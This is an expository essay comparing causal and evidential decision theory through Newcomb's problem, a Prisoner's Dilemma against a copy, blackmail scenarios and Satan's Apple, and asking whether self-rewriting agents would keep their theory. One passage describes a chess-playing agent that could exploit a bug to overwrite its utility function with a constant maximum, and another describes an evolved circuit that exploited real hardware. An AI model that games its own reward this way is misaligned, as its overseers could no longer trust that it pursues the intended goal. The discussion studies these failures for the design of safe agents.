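# Reflective inconsistency in causal decision theory and the requirements for a formal theory of decision

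## What a decision procedure must specify and what the standard theories compute

Under causal decision theory (CDT), a rational agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Philosophers developed CDT in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in response to a puzzle about a predictor and two boxes, and it is now the standard theory in academic decision theory. Its main rival is evidential decision theory (EDT), under which a rational agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on learning that the agent does it. The two theories agree about most everyday choices.

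In some situations, an agent that follows CDT can work out, by CDT's own standard, that it would do better to follow something else. A theory that allows this is reflectively inconsistent. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a defect, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to write down a decision procedure that is precise enough to implement and good enough that an agent using it would keep it. That person has to know what a decision procedure consists of and what CDT and EDT compute.

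### Acts, states and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. The acts are taking the umbrella and leaving it. The states are the things outside the walker's control that affect how the choice turns out, here rain or no rain. Each combination of act and state leads to one of three outcomes: the walker ends up dry but encumbered, wet, or dry with free hands.

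This setup also needs two kinds of number, credences and utilities. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Here the walker has credence 0.6 in rain. A utility measures how strongly the walker prefers an outcome. These preferences need not be selfish, since a person may prefer giving money away to spending it on dinner, and utilities need not be amounts of money or pleasure.

| | Rain (credence 0.6) | No rain (credence 0.4) |
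|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | wet: 0 | dry, free: 10 |

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. The choice depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. If being encumbered is worth 4, being wet 2 and being free 8, the ranking of outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

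The umbrella case is easy in that taking an umbrella does not affect the weather, but people's acts do affect other states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and concludes that he should not study. He overlooks that studying raises the probability of passing. The weights in the average must therefore be the probabilities of the states on the supposition that the agent does the act. CDT and EDT differ only in how they interpret that supposition.

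### One formula with two weights

Write *a* for an act, *o* for an outcome and U(*o*) for its utility. Both theories then rank acts by the same sum over outcomes:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o*, supposing *a*) × U(*o*)

EDT fills in the weight with an ordinary conditional probability, and CDT fills it in with the probability of the outcome after an intervention:

EDT: P(*o* | *a*) = P(*a* and *o*) / P(*a*)

CDT: P(*o* | do(*a*))

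*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents the theories this way, leaving the weight open and treating each theory as a proposal for what it should be. Yudkowsky and Soares worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. They took the idea from the philosopher James Joyce, a defender of CDT. Joyce holds that the theories agree about how to value prospects but disagree about the standpoint from which an agent should assess its own acts.

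EDT's weight depends only on the agent's credences. The agent must have a credence above zero that it will do *a*, because otherwise the formula divides by zero. Some philosophers, including Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, object to requiring any such credence, because they think a person who is freely deciding whether to do something should not assign a probability to doing it.

The more common objection is that conditional probability tracks evidence rather than influence. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, the result is some evidence that the next toss will also land heads, but it does not influence the next toss. An agent who wants good outcomes, and doesn't separately want signs of them, should apparently care only about influence. CDT uses the do() notation to compute it.

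The notation belongs to the theory of causal graphs. A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the one is a direct cause of the other. Galles and Pearl (2013), in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects*, use a graph about a slippery pavement, and three of its variables are enough here:

rain ← season → sprinkler

The season influences both whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, but neither rain nor the sprinkler influences the other. Suppose that a dry season and a wet season are equally likely, that the chance of rain on a given day is 0.1 in the dry season and 0.5 in the wet, and that the chance of the sprinkler running is 0.8 in the dry season and 0.2 in the wet. Before anyone looks at the sprinkler, the probability of rain is 0.3.

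Seeing the sprinkler running raises the probability that it is the dry season from 0.5 to 0.8, so the probability of rain, P(rain | sprinkler on), drops to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18. Someone who turns the sprinkler on learns nothing about the season, because in that case the season is not why it is running. The probability of rain, P(rain | do(sprinkler on)), therefore stays at 0.3.

In the graph, an intervention deletes the arrows that lead into the variable, sets the variable to the chosen value, and lets the change travel forward along the arrows that lead out of it. In the algebra, it removes one factor. The probability of any combination of season, rain and sprinkler is normally

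P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season)

and after the intervention the last factor drops out, because the sprinkler no longer depends on the season. The randomized trial is a practical version of the same operation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains. When a coin flip determines which patients take a drug, their education and health insurance stop influencing who takes it, and any remaining link between the drug and recovery must come from the drug.

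CDT treats the agent's own act as a variable of this sort. To evaluate an act, the agent cuts it off from its causes, sets its value, and computes its effects. If everything that correlates with the act does so because the act causes it, P(*o* | *a*) and P(*o* | do(*a*)) are equal and the theories select the same act. Both give the right answer for the student deciding whether to study.

CDT is older than this formulation, and not every causal decision theorist accepts the formulation. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, following a suggestion of Robert Stalnaker, used the probability of the conditional "if I were to do *a*, then *o* would come about". Brian Skyrms and David Lewis instead averaged over hypotheses about what the agent can influence, partly because such conditionals may have no definite truth value when chance is involved. For example, there may be no fact about how an untossed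 coin would have landed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these versions make the same recommendations wherever their background assumptions hold. The results below depend only on which variables the act can influence, so they hold for any versions that agree on those variables.

### Newcomb's problem

The theories give different results when something outside the agent's causal control correlates with the agent's choice. Such a decision is called a Newcomblike problem, after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised the original. *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick 1969) introduced it to philosophers.

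An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in box B if and only if it forecast one-boxing. In Nozick's version, the forecast is almost certainly right. Yudkowsky and Soares give the predictor an accuracy of 99%, so box B is full with probability 0.99 given that the agent one-boxes and 0.01 given that it two-boxes. The agent knows all of this.

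| | Box B full | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let a dollar be worth one unit of utility. EDT's values are then:

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So EDT recommends one-boxing, by a very wide margin.

For CDT the agent needs a causal graph, and it has the shape of the sprinkler graph. The agent's disposition takes the place of the season. It is a cause of the act, and by way of the prediction it is a cause of what is in box B. The act and the contents of the box together fix the payoff, but no arrow runs from the act to the box. Intervening on the act cuts its link to the disposition, and the probability that box B is full stays wherever it was. Call that probability *p*:

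One-boxing: *p* × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 for every value of *p*. This is the dominance argument in numerical form, because taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty.

For an agent that follows CDT and knows that it does, the two calculations disagree only about one-boxing, the act the agent will not perform. The agent expects the predictor to have foreseen two-boxing, so its *p* is about 0.01, and two-boxing is worth $11,000 under both theories. One-boxing is worth $990,000 under EDT but $10,000 under CDT, because under CDT the box would almost certainly still have been empty if the agent had one-boxed.

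People who favour one-boxing point out that one-boxers end up richer. Defenders of CDT don't deny this, but they usually answer that the problem rewards irrationality, and that a one-boxer who finds the million would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. They can also accept that it is wise to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction is made, since doing so may affect it, and still hold that one-boxing is a mistake once the boxes are on the table.

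Causal decision theorists also support two-boxing with an analogy. Imagine, contrary to fact, that smoking does not cause lung cancer, and that an arterial lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Smoking would then be evidence of poor health but would have no effect on it. The simplest form of EDT advises an agent who would enjoy smoking to abstain, which seems to confuse a symptom with a cause. Causal decision theorists think one-boxing makes the same mistake. Their argument works against anyone who cannot distinguish the two cases. Richard Jeffrey and Ellery Eells developed refinements of EDT that permit smoking, but agents who follow them also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the analogy because a predictor, unlike a lesion, builds a model of how the agent reasons.

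### The Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy

Newcomb's predictor can seem too contrived to bother with. A second example does without a predictor altogether, and it is also much easier to write down as a program. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use a Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard two-player game in which each player may cooperate or defect, and give it one special condition. The players are identical deterministic agents, and each knows that the other is identical. They play once and cannot communicate. The payoffs to one player are:

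| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

The two agents sit in separate rooms, and neither's act has any effect on the other's. In the causal graph, then, an intervention on one agent's act leaves the other's where it was. Let *p* be the probability that the copy cooperates. CDT's values are:

Cooperate: 2*p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 2*p*

Defect: 3*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1

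Defecting is better by 1 for every value of *p*, so a CDT agent defects. Its copy runs the same calculation and also defects, so each gets 1. An EDT agent conditions on its own act, and its copy is certain to act the same way, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1. Two EDT agents therefore cooperate and get 2 each.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the Prisoners' Dilemma and Newcomb's problem differ only in inessential details. Suppose that each prisoner may take $1,000 or decline it, and that each gets a million dollars if and only if the other declines. Each can then take a sure $1,000, and whether he gets the million does not depend causally on his choice, as in Newcomb's problem. The other prisoner plays the role of the predictor. Lewis held that the best way to predict what someone will do is to put a replica of that person in a replica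 of the situation and watch, and the other prisoner serves as a replica, though often a poor one.

EDT and CDT can disagree even when the replica is a poor predictor of the agent's choice. Lewis calculated how reliable it must be. Let *r* be the sure gain from taking the thousand, divided by what the agent stands to gain from the other party's choice. EDT favours declining the thousand when the average reliability exceeds (1 + *r*)/2. With $1,000 and $1,000,000, this threshold is 0.5005, barely better than chance. In the game above, defecting always adds 1 to the agent's payoff and the copy's cooperation always adds 2, so *r* is one half and the threshold is 0.75. Against an opponent that matches the agent's choice 90% of the time, EDT values cooperating at 1.8 and defecting at 1.2, while CDT still values defecting 1 higher than cooperating.

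Lewis thought it rational to defect however alike the two players are, and however certain they are that they will choose alike. His reason was that the other player will defect or not regardless of what I do, and in either case I am better off defecting. Soares and Fallenstein think this is the wrong answer, because the two acts must match and so it is impossible for only one player to defect. They agree with CDT, though, that a programmer who can alter only one of the agents, after the copying and before the game, should make it defect. A programmer writing the one program that both agents will run should make it cooperate. So part of the dispute is about which of these two situations an agent is in while it is deciding. On Lewis's view, the agent chooses only for itself, and its copy's choice is one more fact about the world.

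### The task

Soares and Fallenstein wanted a process that takes a description of an environment and an agent in it, and returns the agent's best option relative to some set of preferences. Nobody could run this process, because it would need complete knowledge of the world and unlimited computation. It would serve as a definition of a good decision, and practical methods could be judged by how closely they approximate it.

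Soares and Fallenstein wanted the definition because of their concern about artificial agents. A system much more intelligent than people might do enormous damage with one bad decision, and good test results would not be much reassurance, since the system might later meet situations its designers never imagined. They cite an evolutionary algorithm that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell ran to evolve an oscillating circuit. The algorithm would have produced an oscillator on a simulated circuit board, but on real hardware it turned the tracks on the motherboard into a makeshift radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. They argue that trusting a decision procedure outside its test conditions requires knowing why that procedure in particular should choose well.

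The obvious definition is to compute the expected utility that would result from each available act and return the act with the highest, but each step relies on inputs that this definition leaves unspecified. An EDT-style procedure needs a list of acts, a utility function and a probability distribution that covers the agent's own acts and observations. CDT also needs a causal graph in which a single variable represents the agent's act.

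Whoever poses Newcomb's problem supplies the causal graph, but a process that starts from a raw description of an environment has to find it. A sufficiently detailed description contains only transistors or neurons changing state, with nothing labeled "the act", and if the agent is running on several machines at once, it may be unclear where the agent stops and its environment begins. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an agent that might overheat, where some options take more computation to carry out than others. A graph that represents the agent as a single variable omits the facts about heat that the choice depends on. They think graphs could probably capture problems like this, but it isn't obvious how. CDT is therefore an incomplete specification, even for someone who is content to defect against a copy. A further difficulty is explaining what it means to ask what a deterministic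 agent would have got from an act it was never going to perform.

### Three complaints against a theory

Critics of CDT also make complaints about its advice, and they often run three of them together.

One complaint against a decision theory is that it is reflectively inconsistent, meaning that it fails to recommend itself. If an agent that follows the theory can choose which theory to follow from now on, and judges the options by the theory's own standard, it picks a different one. The complaint concerns a choice among theories or programs rather than ordinary acts.

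Another complaint is that the theory leads to choices the agent immediately regrets. Deciding on an act can give the agent evidence about the state of the world, such as what a predictor has done, and that evidence may make another act look better. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent is sure of choosing it. When no act is ratifiable, the agent faces decision instability.

The remaining objection is that the theory can lead to avoidable losses. An agent may accept one or more bets, each acceptable under the theory, and end up worse off than if it had refused them all. This objection is to the result, so it applies even if the agent never regrets anything and never considers changing its theory.

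The game against a copy shows why the distinction matters. Once a CDT agent has settled on defecting, it becomes sure that its copy will defect too, so *p* falls to zero. Defecting is then worth 1 and cooperating is worth 0, so its choice is ratifiable, as is two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. The agent leaves with 1 and has lost nothing it had at the start. Lewis and his opponents disagree about whether the 2 was ever open to it. The question of self-recommendation does not arise while the agent can only cooperate or defect, but it does once the agent can change its own program before it is copied.

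## Checking whether a decision theory would keep itself

Choosing a decision theory is a decision, so a theory that covers every decision also covers the choice of which theory to use. Brian Skyrms based a test on this observation in 1982. He called a sequence of decision problems a world, and asked which theory a given theory would recommend for all the problems in that world. If it recommends a rival that gives conflicting advice, it is not self-recommending.

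### The test

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, made the test precise. For Meacham, a decision problem consists of an agent's credences, its utilities and the acts open to it, and a strategy assigns one of the available acts to every decision problem. Take a theory T and an agent with credences *c* and utilities *u*. The test compares two sets of strategies:

F(T) = the strategies that a follower of T might carry out

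B(T, *c*, *u*) = the strategies that T ranks best, calculating from *c* and *u*

T is self-recommending from the standpoint of *c* and *u* if everything in F(T) is also in B(T, *c*, *u*).

Whether a theory passes can depend on when the agent evaluates it. One example is a CDT agent that will face Newcomb's problem with the 99% accurate predictor. After the forecast, no strategy can influence what is in box B, so two-boxing ranks highest and CDT passes. Before the predictor examines the agent, the agent's strategy does influence the forecast. By CDT's own calculation, a one-boxing strategy is then worth $990,000 and a two-boxing strategy $11,000. CDT fails at this point because an agent that follows it will still take both boxes later.

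Meacham excludes standpoints that produce failures unrelated to any flaw in the theory. One condition is that the agent expects to update by conditionalization, which means that on learning something it adopts the credences it previously held conditional on that thing. Suppose someone knows that a coin landed heads but will forget this before she can bet. She now prefers always betting on heads to following her theory, because she will be applying the theory to credences that her forgetting has made faulty.

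Meacham also requires the agent to expect its utilities to stay the same. A person who values only the happiness of sentient beings, but expects to value only money later in life, will rank a lifetime of promoting happiness above the lifetime her theory will lead to. This ranking again results from the expected change in her values, not from a flaw in the theory.

The last condition is that the agent gives negligible credence to lapsing from the theory. Meacham's example is an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere at the local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Going and not drinking ranks above staying at home, but the theory rightly recommends staying at home because she would probably drink if she went. CDT fails the test even for agents who meet all these conditions.

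### The same rewrite at two different times

Soares and Fallenstein put the game against an exact copy on a timetable:

1. At time 1, the agent may rewrite its own program.
2. At time 2, someone copies the agent.
3. At time 3, each of the two agents may rewrite its own program.
4. At time 4, they play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, for 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect.

At time 1, a CDT agent considers the effects of rewriting itself. Both players will run whatever program it has at time 2, so a program that cooperates yields 2, while CDT, which defects, yields 1. The agent therefore rewrites itself to cooperate, and it would give up anything less than 1 unit of utility to do so.

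Suppose the agent misses the opportunity. At time 3 it can make the same rewrite, but the rewrite now influences only its own play. Defecting is worth 1 more whatever the copy does, as in the original game, so the agent declines. It would need at least 1 extra unit of payoff to accept.

The agent's preferences are the same at both times. It wants the highest payoff for itself, the payoffs are fixed, and it knew the whole timetable from the start. Only the causal graph is different:

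time 1: own play ← rewrite → copy's play

time 3: own rewrite → own play; copy's rewrite → copy's play

An intervention at time 1 affects both players. An intervention at time 3 separates the agent's rewrite from the program both players inherited, so the copy's rewrite stays the same, even though two identical deterministic programs in identical positions must decide alike. Soares and Fallenstein call an agent's preferences, together with its way of constructing counterfactuals, its optimization target. A CDT agent's target drifts over time because at time 3 the agent applies its old preferences to a new set of hypothetical worlds. At time 1, CDT recommends that the agent prevent this drift.

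To achieve this, the agent must also stop using CDT to decide about further rewrites. Suppose that at time 1 it adopted a rule of cooperating but kept using CDT for those decisions. At time 3 it would switch back to defecting to gain the extra unit.

### The theory CDT would adopt

According to Soares and Fallenstein, a CDT agent that can rewrite itself at time *t* should become an agent that from then on does what would have been best according to the causal counterfactuals constructed at time *t*. Some people in the field call this new agent "son of CDT".

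A CDT agent that could replace its decision theory would not choose EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a CDT agent two precommitments. The first binds it to take only box B in Newcomb's problem, and takes effect before the prediction. The second binds it not to smoke, in an imaginary world where a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. The agent accepts the first because it makes the million much more likely. It refuses the second because it would lose a pleasure without improving its health. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the philosopher Simon Burgess for this contrast.

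The successor's choice depends on when the predictor examined the agent. Suppose the agent rewrites itself on a Tuesday, after one predictor examines it on Monday and before another examines it on Wednesday. On Friday, each predictor sets out a pair of boxes under Newcomb's rules. The successor takes one box from the Wednesday predictor and both boxes from the Monday predictor. If both predictors are 99% accurate, it can expect about $990,000 from the Wednesday predictor and $11,000 from the Monday predictor, even though the predictors may have used the same method and the boxes look alike. Defenders of CDT see the date of the rewrite as the point when the agent's influence began, while critics see it as an accident of when the agent got the chance to rewrite itself.

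The cutoff could lead to large losses, because anyone with a copy of an agent's original program can put the agent into a Newcomblike problem that began before its rewrite. Soares and Fallenstein show how with two blackmail problems.

### Counterfactual Blackmail and Retro Blackmail

In the Counterfactual Blackmail problem, an artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher obtains its source code. The researcher is honest, and can perfectly predict any agent whose code is to hand. The researcher has also written a virus that would crash the market and cost both of them at least $150 million. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, and the agent can stop it only by wiring the researcher $100 million. The researcher is very risk-averse, and will release the virus only when quite sure that the agent will pay. The agent's results, in millions of dollars, are:

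| | Researcher releases the virus | Researcher does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent would pay | −100 | 0 |
| Agent would refuse | −150 | 0 |

Once the virus is released, a CDT agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this, so he releases the virus. An agent that would refuse never receives the demand and loses nothing. Before the researcher has the agent's code, CDT ranks refusing higher, and an agent that was sure of becoming a target would pay up to $100 million to make itself unable to give in. This is the same failure as in the copy game, and the agent can avoid it by rewriting itself early enough.

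In the Retro Blackmail problem, that fix no longer works. The researcher now has the agent's original source code. After the researcher acquires the code, but before the researcher decides about the virus, the agent gets a chance to patch itself so that it is committed to refusing. The researcher knows about this chance and has to predict from the original code both whether the agent will take the patch and whether it will pay.

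A CDT agent treats the prediction as beyond its influence, because the prediction depends on the old code and the agent can no longer change what that code was. Let *q* be the probability that the researcher releases the virus. In millions of dollars, the options are worth:

Take the patch: −150*q*

Leave the patch: −100*q*

If *q* is above zero, the agent rejects the patch. It can also work out that the researcher will predict this, so it should become sure that the virus is coming (*q* = 1). The patch then looks $50 million worse than no patch, and Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the agent would pay $49 million to prevent anyone from applying it. The agent would then also hand over the $100 million, losing $149 million in total. An agent whose original code led it to accept the patch would have lost nothing.

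Rewriting itself before the researcher obtains the code doesn't help a CDT agent either. The researcher reads the original version, which the agent cannot influence even in its first moment. The successor that CDT recommends has the same problem, because it evaluates actions by the causal counterfactuals that held at the moment of the rewrite.

CDT passes Skyrms's test in Retro Blackmail. From every standpoint the agent occupies, declining the patch and paying ranks highest. So an agent can reach a theory that it would keep and still lose money to anyone with a copy of its original program. Soares and Fallenstein see this as a reason not to build a CDT agent and trust it to improve itself. A causal decision theorist can reply that the agent made the best of a bad position. The programmer is in a better position because, before the code exists, the choice of what to write influences what the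 researcher will read. CDT itself therefore advises the programmer to write an agent that takes the patch.

### Whether the old code is out of reach

The argument about Retro Blackmail depends on the claim that the patch cannot influence the researcher's model of the agent. In the causal graph, arrows run from the original code to the researcher's model and to the agent's decision about the patch, but no arrow runs from the decision to the model. Newcomb's problem has the same causal structure, so a causal decision theorist who takes both boxes there has no obvious ground for rejecting the claim about the patch.

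But the claim is false if the researcher can find out about the patch. A researcher who saw the patched code would not release the virus, so the patch would save the agent $100 million and a CDT agent would adopt it. A very risk-averse researcher has good reason to check the current code, and the agent has good reason to show it. The problem must therefore assume that the researcher relies only on the old copy.

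A CDT agent may also be unsure whether it is the real agent or a simulation used to predict the real agent's choice. Suppose the researcher makes the prediction by running the old code in a simulation of the agent's situation. The simulated agent then faces the same decision about the patch, with the same evidence as the real one. Let *s* be the agent's credence that it is simulated, and suppose that in either case it cares about the real agent's money. If it is simulated, taking the patch causes the researcher to hold back the virus, which saves the real agent $100 million. If it is real and the virus is coming anyway, taking the patch costs $50 million. CDT then recommends the patch whenever 100*s* > 50(1 − *s*), which simplifies to *s* > 1/3.

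This escape is not always available, because the researcher might predict the agent by proving something about its code without running it. The agent would then have no reason to think it was in a simulation. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that their figure of $49 million depends on how one draws the causal graph. The figure is correct for a CDT agent that is sure it is the real agent and that nobody is looking at its current code.

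### EDT and the transparent boxes

EDT avoids some of these failures. An EDT agent cooperates with its copy, so it doesn't need a rewrite at time 1 or time 3. It also takes the patch in Retro Blackmail, because taking it is evidence that the researcher foresaw this and will leave the agent alone.

In Counterfactual Blackmail, though, EDT does no better than CDT. Once the virus is out, an EDT agent takes the release as given, compares losing $100 million with losing $150 million, and pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. Before the release, an EDT agent would rank refusing above paying.

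Meacham shows the same kind of failure with a version of Newcomb's problem from Gibbard and Harper. Both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees their contents before choosing. The rules exclude agents whose dispositions would make a correct prediction impossible, such as one that takes both boxes if it sees the million and only the empty box if it doesn't.

EDT recommends one-boxing in the original problem because the act is evidence about the contents. Once the agent can see the contents, the act is no longer evidence of anything it cares about. If it sees the million, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if it sees an empty box, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing, so an EDT agent takes both boxes in either case. The predictor expects this and almost always leaves the million out.

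If the predictor is 99% accurate, then before the agent looks, EDT values taking one box whatever the agent sees at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000. Its followers will nevertheless take both, so EDT is not self-recommending. CDT also recommends taking both transparent boxes, and it fails the same test whenever the test is applied early enough for the agent's strategy to influence the prediction.

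### Satan's Apple

All of these examples involve somebody who predicts or copies the agent, but the problem can also arise without one. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes such a case, so a designer can't ignore the problem just because they expect no predictors.

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. She may take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. In Meacham's version, the first piece is half the apple and is worth 1/2 to Eve, the second is worth 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and expulsion is worth −10. Each offer takes half as long as the one before, so all of them fit into two minutes.

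Suppose Eve is certain that taking or refusing one piece will not influence what she does about the others. If she is going to take infinitely many other pieces, refusing this one won't prevent her expulsion. If she is going to take only finitely many others, taking this one won't get her expelled. Either way, taking it leaves her better off by the value of the piece, so under CDT she should take it. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when refusing them all would have left her with 0.

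Taking the first hundred pieces and stopping would have given Eve 1 − 1/2¹⁰⁰, almost the whole apple. CDT ranks that strategy far above the one a CDT agent follows. There is no best strategy, because stopping one piece later is always slightly better. Meacham handles this by counting any option within a tiny margin of the upper limit as good enough, and −9 is far outside that margin. EDT also fails if Eve thinks her choice about one piece is no evidence about her choices on the others.

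Arntzenius and colleagues point out that the assumption of no influence is essential. If Eve believed that taking the first piece would cause her to take all the rest, and that refusing it would cause her to refuse them all, then under CDT she should refuse it.

The case also depends on there being infinitely many pieces. If there were a thousand, and Eve were expelled only for taking all of them, she would refuse the thousandth because taking it would get her expelled. With infinitely many pieces, no single piece makes that difference. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, a later paper on the case, attributes the problem to a discontinuity. As Eve plans to take more pieces, the value of her plan approaches 1, but the plan at the limit is worth −9. Satan's Apple therefore shows that CDT can fail Skyrms's test without a predictor, but it should worry a designer of finite machines much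 less than blackmail does.

### Where rewriting is harmless

A formal result by Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, appears to show that a competent agent would never want to replace its own way of deciding. At every step in their model, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the policy it will follow at the next step. The environment then returns a percept, which is what the agent observes.

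Whether the freedom to modify itself harms an agent depends on how the agent values the future. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface, which lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns the maximum value of 1. An agent that evaluates each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment makes this change, and then has no reason to play well. An agent that ignores the effects of rewriting itself is indifferent to the change, and may damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent predicts how its rewritten self would behave and judges that behaviour by its present utility function. It leaves the bug alone because its rewritten self would be worse at winning chess games.

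Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy makes only harmless changes to its policy. Whatever policies it adopts later, its actions are as good, by its original standard, as those of its initial policy.

Two assumptions of the model exclude the cases in which CDT fails. The first is that percepts depend on the agent's actions in the world and never on its rewrites of its own program, so nobody in the model reads that program and reacts to it. In Counterfactual Blackmail, the release of the virus is a percept that depends on which policy the agent has adopted, so the theorem doesn't apply. An agent that foresaw this would adopt a policy of refusing, even though that policy would not be optimal, judged act by act, after the release.

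The second is that the agent discounts the future, so what happens late enough can change its total utility only negligibly. Satan's Apple violates this, because the penalty of 10 still depends on Eve's later choices no matter how many pieces she has already considered.

Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, asks the same question about other theories. He imagines an agent that knows it will face some decision problem but not which one, and that must now choose the theory it will use. His basic cases have two options and two states of the world, and the agent has a probability distribution over the possible problems. A theory passes if it permits the agent to choose that same theory when applied to this higher-level choice.

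Pettigrew proves that expected utility theory passes this test in Leonard Savage's version, where the states of the world are independent of the agent's options. In each possible problem, the theory selects an option whose expected utility is at least as high as any other's. Its average expected utility over all the problems is therefore at least as high as any rival theory's.

Theories that give extra weight to bad outcomes do worse on this check. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory values an option at the worst utility it could yield plus each possible improvement, weighted by a function R of the probability of doing at least that well. If R(*p*) = *p*², a fair coin toss that yields a utility of 3 or 0 is worth 0 + 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so the agent prefers a sure 1, although the expected utility of the toss is 1.5.

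Pettigrew calculated how such agents would rate one another's risk functions, using a state with probability 0.3 and treating all problems of this form as equally likely. An agent whose exponent is 2 rates using an exponent between 1.2 and 2 above using its own. Risk-seeking agents also prefer functions closer to neutral. Every exponent he tried fails except 1, which reduces the theory to expected utility theory. He has not proved that every other risk function fails, but the pattern held for another family of functions he tried. Most of the theories he considers for agents with imprecise credences also fail.

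Passing this test is only weak support for a theory by itself. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, passes because every theory has the same worst case when the future problem might yield nothing whatever the agent chooses. A theory that permits every choice also passes.

Savage's version passes this check because the state of the world does not depend on which theory the agent uses. Pettigrew leaves open whether the causal and evidential versions pass. His proof does not apply to either of them when a predictor responds to the agent's theory, as in Meacham's example with transparent boxes.

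### The defence from binding

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who are causal decision theorists, accept that Eve loses the Garden but deny that her loss shows anything wrong with CDT. To make this easier to accept, they imagine Eve being advised by infinitely many people in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece and caring only about Eve's interests. Advisor 37 cannot influence the others, and should therefore advise her to take piece 37. The same reasoning applies to every other advisor, so together they get Eve expelled even though none of them has made a mistake.

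Arntzenius and colleagues think that standards of rationality apply to single decisions, so if each of Eve's choices is rational, there is no further sense in which the whole sequence is irrational. She lacks the power to bind herself, or precommit. If she could irrevocably commit herself to taking a million pieces and no more, CDT would permit her to do so.

Meacham states the general idea as the Binding Principle: a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Agents who can bind themselves have extra options, because at each point they can choose any strategy and go straight to the outcome it would have led to.

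Strength of will is different from such a bond and would not help. An agent with perfect resolve that plans in accordance with CDT ends up where any other CDT agent does, and if it carried out a plan that violated CDT, it would no longer be following CDT. The bond must also be extremely reliable. Arntzenius and colleagues note that if Eve had even a one-in-ten-million chance of slipping on each later piece, independently of the others, she would be certain to take infinitely many.

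The principle would excuse the failures of both standard theories. Eve would bind herself to taking a finite number of pieces, and an EDT agent would bind itself to taking one box before looking at the transparent boxes. But a CDT agent that can bind itself still gets only $1,000 in a case Meacham describes, where the predictor makes the forecast before the agent is born. The agent takes both boxes because no commitment it makes can influence that forecast. Retro Blackmail has the same structure.

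Meacham (2009), in the preprint of *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects the principle. He compares it to a reply that some causal decision theorists make about decision instability, where whatever act the agent settles on, some other act looks better. They argue that the instability should not count against CDT because it tends to go away if the agent can let a random device decide. Meacham objects that an agent with such a device faces a different problem, because it has more options and the predictor must be unable to foresee what the device will do. How well a theory does in the new problem is irrelevant to how well it does in the original. A random device is desirable, but so is omniscience, and the desirability of omniscience does not excuse a theory for giving bad advice to people who lack it.

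Meacham says the same about binding. Telling Eve that she would have been fine if she could have bound herself amounts to saying that she would have been fine in a different situation. He grants that if no theory could avoid a bad result without binding, it would be unfair to hold that result against any one theory. But some theories do avoid it without binding, including his own proposal, on which agents should do what they would have wanted to bind themselves to do.

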